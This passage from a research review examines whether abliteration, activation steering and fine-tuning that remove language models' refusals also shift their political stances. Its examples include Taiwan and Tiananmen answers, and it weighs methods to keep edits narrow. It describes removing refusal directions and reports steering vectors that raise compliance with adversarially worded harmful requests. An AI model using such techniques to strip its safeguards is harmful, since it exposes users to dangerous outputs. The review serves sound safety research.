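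The same effect misled Ko in a pilot study. When asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, the original Bolt answered no and the abliterated Bolt answered yes. Ko first hypothesized that alignment training had hidden a leaning towards the PRC and that abliteration had exposed it. In the full study, the probability of a yes to this question rose from 0.42 to 0.60. The original had been close to undecided, so a general increase in yes answers was enough to change its answer. But the abliterated Bolt also became more likely to say that Taiwan is a country, with the probability rising from 0.22 to 0.51.

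Bolt is a weak test of what happens when a model stops refusing, because the original declined only one of 243 open questions. According to the description published with the abliterated version, the edit also removed only about half of the refusal direction from some of the matrices. This edit made Bolt more agreeable, but we can't tell from this result whether a more complete removal would have changed its stance.

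### Qwen stops refusing and partly changes its answers

The original Qwen refused 26 of 243 open questions, including 23 of the 27 about 1989, while the abliterated version refused none. Ablating a direction for ordinary safety refusals can therefore remove political refusals too, at least in this model. But when Frank ablated the safety direction in Qwen3-8B, many political refusals remained.

Acquiescence can't explain the change in Qwen's score, because Qwen answered yes to the PRC side less often after abliteration. Release fits the results on 1989 well. The original model declined most open questions about 1989, and scores on that subject rose by 0.43 to 0.61, compared with 0.21 to 0.34 on sovereignty. In Traditional Chinese, the original model's probability of answering yes was almost the same for the statement that the army fired on civilians (0.57) as for its denial (0.58). After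 abliteration, the two probabilities differed by 0.63. When a format allows only yes or no, refusal may show up as near-equal answers to a statement and its denial. But whether the army fired on civilians is a question of fact, so the edit released knowledge here more than a political view.

The shift in sovereignty scores is harder to explain, because the original Qwen refused only 3 of the 216 open questions that were not about 1989. Abliteration may also have disrupted a scripted way of answering. The phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant appeared 166 times in the original's answers, nearly always at the start. It appeared 115 times in the abliterated model's answers, 85 of them near the start. The original also replied in Simplified characters to 42 of 81 questions written in Traditional ones, while the abliterated version did so only 12 times. Ko suggests that the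 developer trained these habits together with the refusals. If so, the shift could count as release, with the scripted line acting as a partial refusal, or as entanglement between refusing and reciting, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Qwen still favoured the PRC position after abliteration. Its probability of answering yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" was 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. In Traditional Chinese, the combined score for that statement and its opposite even moved towards the PRC. The original model had tended to agree with both, with probabilities of 0.92 for the statement and 0.68 for its opposite. After the edit, the probability for the opposite fell to 0.28, so the model favoured the PRC position more consistently.

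Its answers about 1989 also contained some official language. In one, it wrote that people usually call the events the June Fourth incident or the "1989 turmoil", a term derived from official usage. In Simplified Chinese, it leaned towards accepting both that the movement was a "counter-revolutionary riot" (0.60) and that it was peaceful and pro-democracy (0.67). Removing a refusal can therefore uncover a mixture of fact and official narrative.

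Two features of the Qwen pair weaken the case that removing refusal caused these changes. Both models use weights compressed to roughly two bits each, and the abliterated version stores 89 of its 144 edited matrices at higher precision than the original does, which could account for part of the difference. The control scores hardly changed, which is evidence against a general improvement, but they were already above 0.9 and had little room to rise. Ko also confirmed which matrices differ but did not recompute their values. As Ko notes, a file made by fine-tuning the same matrices would have passed the same check. Compression might also interact with stance or with the edit in both pairs, so the results may not hold for the full-precision models.

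### Script, wording and context

The script of a question changed Bolt's answers far more than abliteration did. These are the scores on the 16 sovereignty pairs:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a system prompt | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

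Abliteration changed the gap between Traditional and Simplified Chinese from 0.53 to 0.51 in Bolt and from 0.29 to 0.35 in Qwen. The original Bolt's probability of answering yes to "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Both models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the control countries in every script, so the gap isn't simply due to the models reading Simplified Chinese less well.

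Ko suspects that the model uses the script as a cue to the kind of source a sentence probably comes from. To check whether this is plausible, Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese documents from a public collection of web text. Among those that mention Taiwan, 14.5 per cent of the Simplified documents and 3.9 per cent of the Traditional ones used terms typical of the PRC's framing. The collection is not either model's training data, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. If Ko is right, the lean comes from what the model learned to predict in pretraining, and there is little reason to expect removing refusal to correct it.

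Ko also rewrote the sovereignty pairs to say "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan", and to give the PRC its full name. Scores rose by 0.10 to 0.33, depending on the model and script. In every script, the new wording changed Bolt's scores more than abliteration did. A political shift of 0.05 after an edit is therefore smaller than the shift a researcher could cause by rephrasing the test.

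Ko produced the largest effect by adding four sentences to the abliterated Qwen's prompt. They said, among other things, that the ROC is a sovereign state outside the PRC's jurisdiction and that the model should not present Beijing's claims as fact. The sovereignty score rose to at least 0.93 in every script, and the gap between scripts almost disappeared. Since the prompt contains the answers to many of the questions, this measures how readily the model follows instructions, and a prompt with the opposite content might work equally well. It still shows that context could override the position left after abliteration. The scores on 1989 also rose, from between 0.42 and 0.67 to between 0.82 and 0.90, although the prompt doesn't mention those events.

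### Steering stance after refusal is gone

Ko also tried to close the script gap by steering the abliterated Bolt. The steering direction was the average difference between the Traditional and Simplified versions of the same prompts, minus the part that also appeared in prompts about the control countries. It separated the two scripts on prompts not used to compute it, in every recorded layer from 20 to 80. But adding it moved the Simplified score on those prompts by at most 0.03 from 0.35, except when the steering was strong enough to make all answers worse. The late attention heads in Kim and colleagues' experiments behaved similarly. Ko did not try ablating the direction.

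A stance direction worked slightly better. For each training statement, Ko recorded the model's activations when it gave the answer that favours the ROC and when it gave the answer that favours the PRC, then took the difference between the two averages. Half of the statements supported each side, so "yes" and "no" appeared equally often in both sets and the direction could not simply track agreement. Ko chose the layer and strength by a rule fixed in advance and tested the direction on eight new pairs. Steering along this direction raised the score by 0.05 in Traditional Chinese, 0.06 in Simplified and 0.04 in English, where the 95 per cent interval included zero. Steering the opposite way lowered it by 0.07 to 0.11. The drops were larger partly because the model already scored 0.65 to 0.79 on the new pairs, which left more room to fall than to rise.

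The stance direction still had an effect after abliteration had at least partly removed the model's refusal direction, which bears directly on whether stance and refusal are causally separable. But Ko steered only the abliterated model, so a full test would also add the same vector to the original Bolt and compare the effects. The stance direction and the refusal direction used for the edit come from the same layer, so their cosine similarity would be easy to measure.

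### Side effects where nothing was refused

When a model never refuses a task, abliteration has no refusals to remove. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used such a task to look for side effects. Fafuła compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with abliterated versions from a single publisher. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the coming week. Both versions of each model received the same reports and debate transcripts for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, and made every decision five times. The original models made 10,800 of the 21,600 decisions and never refused.

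Share prices are nearly unpredictable over one week, so a consistent difference between two models reflects inclination rather than skill. The table shows the change from the original model to the abliterated one.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
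| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported only the one about optimism. The Polish market's rise over the period does not explain this result, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market. The abliterated versions were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

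The registered prediction about confidence concerned scores of 0.45 or less, but hardly any answers contained scores that low, so the test was uninformative. The changes in average confidence come from a later, exploratory analysis. They have opposite signs in Qwen and Gemma, and the 95 per cent intervals exclude zero, but Qwen's change is about 14 times as large as Gemma's. The results on doubt are also exploratory, because Fafuła did not fix the list of words before the run.

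Fafuła concludes that abliteration caused collateral damage rather than releasing a hidden disposition. He argues that the original models had no refusals that could have hidden one, and that a general loss of inhibition should have raised both models' confidence, which instead changed in opposite directions. The first point is stronger. The two models could have held back in different ways before the edit, so the opposite changes don't rule out a hidden disposition.

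The edit might also cause optimism more directly than the term "collateral damage" suggests. Arditi and colleagues warned that their refusal direction might represent danger. If it does, removing it could make a model less sensitive to risk of any kind, including the risk that a share price will fall. Fafuła proposes to compare the refusal direction with a direction for optimism and caution in each model, which would test this. Fafuła also leaves open the possibility of a general shift towards positive or agreeable answers, which would make the result more like the acquiescence in Bolt.

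None of the decisions was political, so the study is evidence that abliteration has side effects, not that it changes political stance. But such a side effect could look like a change in stance on a political questionnaire. If the questionnaire's hopeful statements came mostly from one side, a model that had become more optimistic would appear to have moved towards that side. The study covers only one publisher's edits and one role, with prompts in Polish.

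Fafuła's problems with published models are also a reason for caution about the Qwen pair in Ko's study. In a pilot, Fafuła compared two models compressed with different tools and found that abliteration seemed to remove doubt. With uncompressed weights, the result for Gemma's stated confidence reversed. Fafuła later discovered that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, and collected all 5,400 of its decisions again. Ko checked that the Qwen models' templates matched, but the two models still differ in precision.

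### Telling the explanations apart

Neither Ko nor Fafuła included the control described earlier, a random edit that changes the activations as much as the real one does. That control would show how much of a shift in political stance comes from removing refusal and how much comes simply from altering the weights.

A second test would be to ablate, one at a time, the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found in the same model. If a model's political answers change because it no longer refuses, they should change in much the same way whichever direction researchers ablate. If refusals stay equally low but the political shift varies with the direction, the shift depends on what else that direction represents, and ablating a different one might avoid it.

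## Can one value be edited without moving others?

Steering one behaviour usually changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours each. Another model scored the output on 67 behaviours, from coding habits to caution about harmful requests. Depending on the model, 33 to 50 per cent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

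Many of these side effects may reflect a single change in how fully the model answers, because one pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, explains about 64 per cent of the variation. The scores also deserve some caution, because blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. None of the seven groups of behaviours was political.

*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) found that raw refusal vectors also carry unrelated content, such as style and reasoning. Researchers have tried several ways to narrow an edit, each based on a different assumption about what causes the side effects.

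### Subtracting the protected direction

Orthogonalisation subtracts from the edit vector v its component along the direction to be protected. For a stance edit that should leave the refusal direction r alone, the corrected vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r

Suppose v has length one and a cosine of −0.3 with r. Steering along v with a strength of 10 lowers the reading along r by 3. Steering along v' with the same strength leaves that reading unchanged, and v' has length √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95. If the cosine were −0.8, the length of v' would be only 0.6, and much of the intended effect might be lost.

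The correction is exact only at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Suppose v' has a component of 0.5 along another direction u, and a later layer subtracts a fifth of the reading along u from the reading along r. A push of 10 along v' raises the reading along u by 5, which lowers the reading along r by 1. This restores a third of the original disturbance, even though every step is linear. Real layers are nonlinear, so they can also couple the two in other ways.

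*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested whether steering six models along vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal changed how often they complied with harmful requests. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally weakened refusal. Testing only plainly worded requests would have missed most of the effect, because compliance on those typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. With prompts designed to get round refusal, compliance often rose by more than 30 points for some traits, and the largest increase was 57 points.

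One of these vectors, which contrasts opposition to LGBTQ rights with support for them, is closer to a stance direction than the earlier persona direction is. It overlapped positively with the refusal direction. Steering towards opposition reduced compliance with harmful requests and made Qwen models refuse many more harmless ones. The models may treat this position as close to hate speech, which would fit the refusals that Kabir and colleagues saw when Llama adopted a conservative persona. Because the result covers only one issue, we can't infer from it whether a direction for views on taxation would also overlap with refusal.

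In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it weakened refusal. The correlations were between −0.92 and −0.95 for one type of adversarial prompt, though the reported statistics imply that each was based on only about nine vectors. Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The choice of prompts might explain it, because Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests, which are less likely to reveal a weakened refusal mechanism.

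Orthogonalisation reduced the average disturbance by only 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models, which suggests that overlap with r did not cause all the damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* attributes the rest to other refusal directions and to later layers that restore the component orthogonalisation removed.

### Learning what to subtract

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, also subtracted one direction from the steering vector, but they found it by optimisation instead of using the refusal direction. They searched for a direction whose removal kept refusals of harmful requests at least as frequent as in the unsteered model. They constrained the search so that the steered model's output stayed close to what the original vector produced and refusals of harmless requests did not rise.

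They tested the method on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, averaged over the three behaviours and seven ways of presenting the requests.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
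| Refusal direction subtracted | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction subtracted | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Subtracting the refusal direction undid 13, 45 and 15 per cent of the increase in the three models. Subtracting the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The intended effects mostly survived, averaging 105 per cent of their original size in Qwen2.5-7B, 88 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 113 per cent in Llama.

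Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component of the vector. However, the method can subtract any direction, so the corrected vector can point anywhere within 90 degrees of the original. The search may therefore have found a different vector with a similar effect, rather than removing a harmful part of the original. This hardly matters for steering a model, but it weakens the inference that the original vector contained two separate parts.

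The corrected vectors also made both Qwen models refuse more harmful requests than they do without steering. By the definition used here, this is still entanglement, although most people would welcome the side effect. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points. The method protects only the behaviours specified in the search, and political stance was not one of them.

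Refusal can involve several directions, but subtracting more than one of them brought little benefit in a test on one Qwen vector. Subtracting two learned directions reduced harmful answers slightly more than subtracting one, but it cut the intended effect by more than half. Subtracting four or eight protected refusal no better than subtracting one.

### Discounting ordinary variation

The regression-based vectors of García-Ferrero and colleagues, described earlier, don't need a list of protected directions. They give less weight to axes along which ordinary prompts vary a lot, on the assumption that pushing along those axes would disturb ordinary text.

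Suppose two groups of prompts differ by 1 on each of two axes, and ordinary prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the first axis and 10 on the second. Difference-in-means weights the axes equally, so a push of length 5 moves the activation by about 3.5 along each. The regression divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.01. A push of the same length moves the activation by almost 5 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second.

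This way of correcting a stance vector protects a behaviour only if that behaviour varies among the reference prompts. If all of those prompts are harmless, activations may hardly vary along the refusal direction, and the regression would then give that direction more weight. The reference prompts should therefore include requests that the model refuses.

The correction also did not work by itself. With varied training prompts, a plain difference-in-means vector left the model refusing 59 per cent of political questions and kept 92 per cent of safety refusals. Adding the correction made both results worse, raising political refusals to 67 per cent and reducing the share of safety refusals kept to 87 per cent. The selective result reported earlier also depended on weighting the prompts.

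### Resetting to a baseline

Affine ablation is the variant mentioned earlier that resets the component along a direction to a baseline instead of zero:

h' = h − (h·v)v + mv

where m is the average reading along v on a chosen set of reference prompts.

This might matter for stance. The aligned Llama model had an average reading of 0.169 on Tam's partisan direction while it wrote balanced text. Setting that reading to zero would move the activation left by about the distance between the average Republican and Democratic tweets, while setting it to 0.169 would leave typical balanced text where it was.

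*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) combines affine ablation with steering to control refusal in ten models. It reports more precise control than earlier methods, including in models that produced incoherent text after plain ablation.

In *SteeringSafety*, affine ablation was better than plain ablation for some targets and worse for others. Siu and colleagues divided each method's effect on its target by its entanglement score, so a higher ratio means more of the intended change for the same side effects. For refusal, affine ablation had ratios of 7.9 in Llama and 9.7 in Qwen, compared with 6.7 and 4.6 for plain ablation. For bias, plain ablation did better in all three models, with ratios of 5.2 to 6.9 compared with 2.0 to 4.2. The baseline may not explain these differences, because affine ablation acted at one layer and plain ablation acted at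 all of them.

A political edit also requires someone to choose the reference prompts. The neutral point would differ depending on whether the average is taken over congressional speeches, news reports or the model's own answers, and the formula provides no basis for choosing among them.

### Editing only some prompts

Conditional steering leaves the vector as it is and limits when it acts. The model compares the activation for each prompt with a condition vector c, and the edit applies only if the two are similar enough:

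h' = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and h' = h otherwise

Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with steering that had neither a condition nor their usual check on ordinary text. For edits to refusal, conditional steering was about as effective and caused much less entanglement, nearly as little as steering with the usual check. It did worse on bias because the prompts about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the edit often acted when it shouldn't have. Some side effects also persisted in other edits. For example, a conditional edit against hallucination still left Llama partly willing to answer harmful requests.

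A political edit could be applied only to prompts that activate a political-sensitivity direction. In four of the five models that Frank compared, this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful requests, so a question about fraud, for example, should rarely trigger the edit. But the condition only limits which prompts are edited, so a request for a smear campaign, which is both political and harmful, would still trigger the edit with all its side effects.

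Another option is to steer the protected value back to where it was. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when several values were steered at once, the effects did not simply add up. When researchers steered towards conformity and hedonism together, one tended to dominate the other. Steering strongly towards universalism (concern for all people and for nature) could lower conformity even while they were steering conformity up. Correcting a political lean while reinforcing refusal might run into the same problem.

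### Does retraining do better?

Fine-tuning, the main alternative to editing activations, also has political side effects. Kamal and colleagues found shifts on the Political Compass Test even after training on neutral text, and these shifts also appeared on a second questionnaire, 8 Values.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether a narrow opinion spreads to other subjects. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic language and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. They also made smaller sets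 resembling what a company might use.

A model judge placed each answer on a political scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change from the original GPT-4.1. Positive numbers are shifts to the left.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
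| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and scores in school mathematics stayed within one point of the original model's. The pattern was nearly the same with three other judges (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The balanced economics set also moved the model to the right, so balanced data can still shift a model from its starting position.

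To test how much of this required training, Graham and colleagues instead put five of the examples in the original model's prompt. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects, so the prompt was the narrower edit, though it may also have been a weaker one. Ko's system prompt moved answers about Taiwan more than abliteration did, which is another reason to try prompting before more invasive methods.

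The effects were smaller in other tests. In Gemma-3 12B, the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09. On OpinionsQA, a set of survey questions, right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1's partisan score from 0.05 to 0.01, and left-leaning training moved it to 0.07. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also reduced the shifts. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two.

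One result from Graham and colleagues suggests that a model's political stance and its restraint changed together. They used two sets of 85 leading questions, one inviting extreme right-wing views and the other extreme left-wing views, and scored how extreme the answers were. Training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on the right-wing set and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the left-wing set. A move to the right would not obviously make a model endorse left-wing extremism more often, so the training may also have weakened whatever normally stops the model from endorsing extreme views. Another possibility is that the judge counted extreme right-wing replies to the left-wing questions.

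None of this shows that steering is the more precise method. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to produce the same change in stance, then compare their effects on refusal.

### The same vector works unevenly

An edit can be narrow on average and still change individual answers in unwanted ways. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested vectors for 40 data sets on two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For several data sets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half the inputs. An average can hide such changes. For example, if a vector moves 60 political answers right by 0.5 and 40 left by 0.5, the average shift is only 0.1 to the right.

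Some of the unevenness came from the question format. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that "yes" and "no" were the target answer equally often. Steering still tended to work better when the target was "yes", though this varied between data sets. A political questionnaire on which most right-wing answers are "yes" could therefore overstate a vector's effect.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined what predicts whether a steering vector will work, using 36 data sets and Llama-2-7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two sets of examples well. Researchers can check both before steering. Braun also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors with different directions that worked about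 equally well. Two equally good stance vectors could therefore have different cosine similarities with the refusal vector, and a researcher could choose the one that overlaps less.

### A test for a targeted edit

None of the studies described so far directly tests whether stance can be edited without changing refusal, and refusal without changing stance. Such a test would compare the unedited model with versions that have the refusal direction, the stance direction, or both ablated. Each edit needs its own test because side effects are often asymmetric. In one of the models that Ong and colleagues tested, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

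If stance and refusal are separable, the results should look like this:

| Direction ablated | Refusal of harmful requests | Political stance |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Falls sharply | Changes no more than with random directions |
| Stance | Changes no more than with random directions | Moves towards neutral |
| Both | Falls as much as with refusal alone | Moves as much as with stance alone |
| Sentiment | Changes no more than with random directions | Changes no more than with random directions |

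An edit must first change the value it targets. Ong and colleagues built 67 directions for each model, and between 15 and 20 of them failed to do this. Ablating a stance direction may also fail, as it often did for Tam. Researchers would then have to steer along the direction both ways instead.

The versions with both directions ablated would show whether the effects are causally independent. Write S₀ for the stance score of the unedited model, Sₚ and Sᵣ for the scores after ablating stance and refusal, and Sₚᵣ for the score after ablating both. The interaction is

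(Sₚᵣ − Sᵣ) − (Sₚ − S₀)

and it is zero if ablating stance has the same effect with or without refusal. The same calculation with refusal rates tests the other direction.

The political items should be pairs of opposing statements, scored only where every version of the model answers. Some pairs should cover subjects the model normally declines to discuss, and others should cover subjects it always discusses, such as taxation. Given the trait vector results, the harmful requests should include adversarially worded ones.

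The random directions have to change the activations by as much as the real edit does. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) used one random perpendicular direction as a control for each pair of values. More draws would be better, because a single draw can't show how much random edits differ from each other. With 20 random edits, the probability that the real edit has the largest side effect by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Researchers should also try several strengths, since stronger steering made the text in that study less coherent, and incoherent text can get almost any political score.

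A finding of "no significant change" isn't enough to show that an edit left other values alone, because a small test will miss most changes. Suppose the change in the paired score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across items. With 19 pairs, the number Ko used for Taiwan and Tiananmen, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.13 either side of the average. Narrowing that to 0.025 would take about 550 pairs. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a shift they would tolerate, and the shifts caused by rewording the questions are a sensible guide.

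Testing an edit on one model in one language is not enough to answer this question. In *SteeringSafety*, edits meant to reduce hallucination moved Gemma and Llama in opposite political directions, and several of Frank's models refused sensitive questions only in Chinese. Edits also carry over between languages. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), vectors for Chinese social values, computed from Chinese text, shifted answers in all five other languages tested. In Qwen3-8B, the side effects on knowledge were largest in the humanities, one of three subject areas measured, so anyone making a political edit should also test the model's knowledge of history and law.

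### A reason to stop, or a problem to manage?

One response to imperfect separation is to avoid editing values this way. Side effects are common, and subtracting the known refusal direction removes only a small part of them. Tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to measure, so an edit meant to correct a political lean could weaken refusal of adversarial requests while routine checks still looked normal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* describes the tension between control and safety as a fundamental trade-off.

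Li and Kasneci reject that view and argue that steering need not come at an unavoidable cost to safety. Their own results support them for three behaviours, and García-Ferrero and colleagues' selective vector supports them for political refusals in one large model. Side effects are also partly predictable. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to fit a matrix W that approximates how activations change between the edited layer and a later one. With a probe q for another behaviour at the later layer, they forecast the side effect of steering along v as

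(Wv)·q

Among the largest predicted side effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast can therefore help decide what to test first, but it cannot replace the test.

The evidence suggests treating the edit as an engineering problem when the behaviour to be protected is known and easy to measure, such as refusal of harmful requests. It also suggests caution about trying to change one political value without affecting any others, because nobody has a complete list of those values. The risk depends on the purpose of the edit as well, since a researcher can measure a side effect and discard the model, but a company that edits a widely used assistant exposes its users to any side effects its tests missed.
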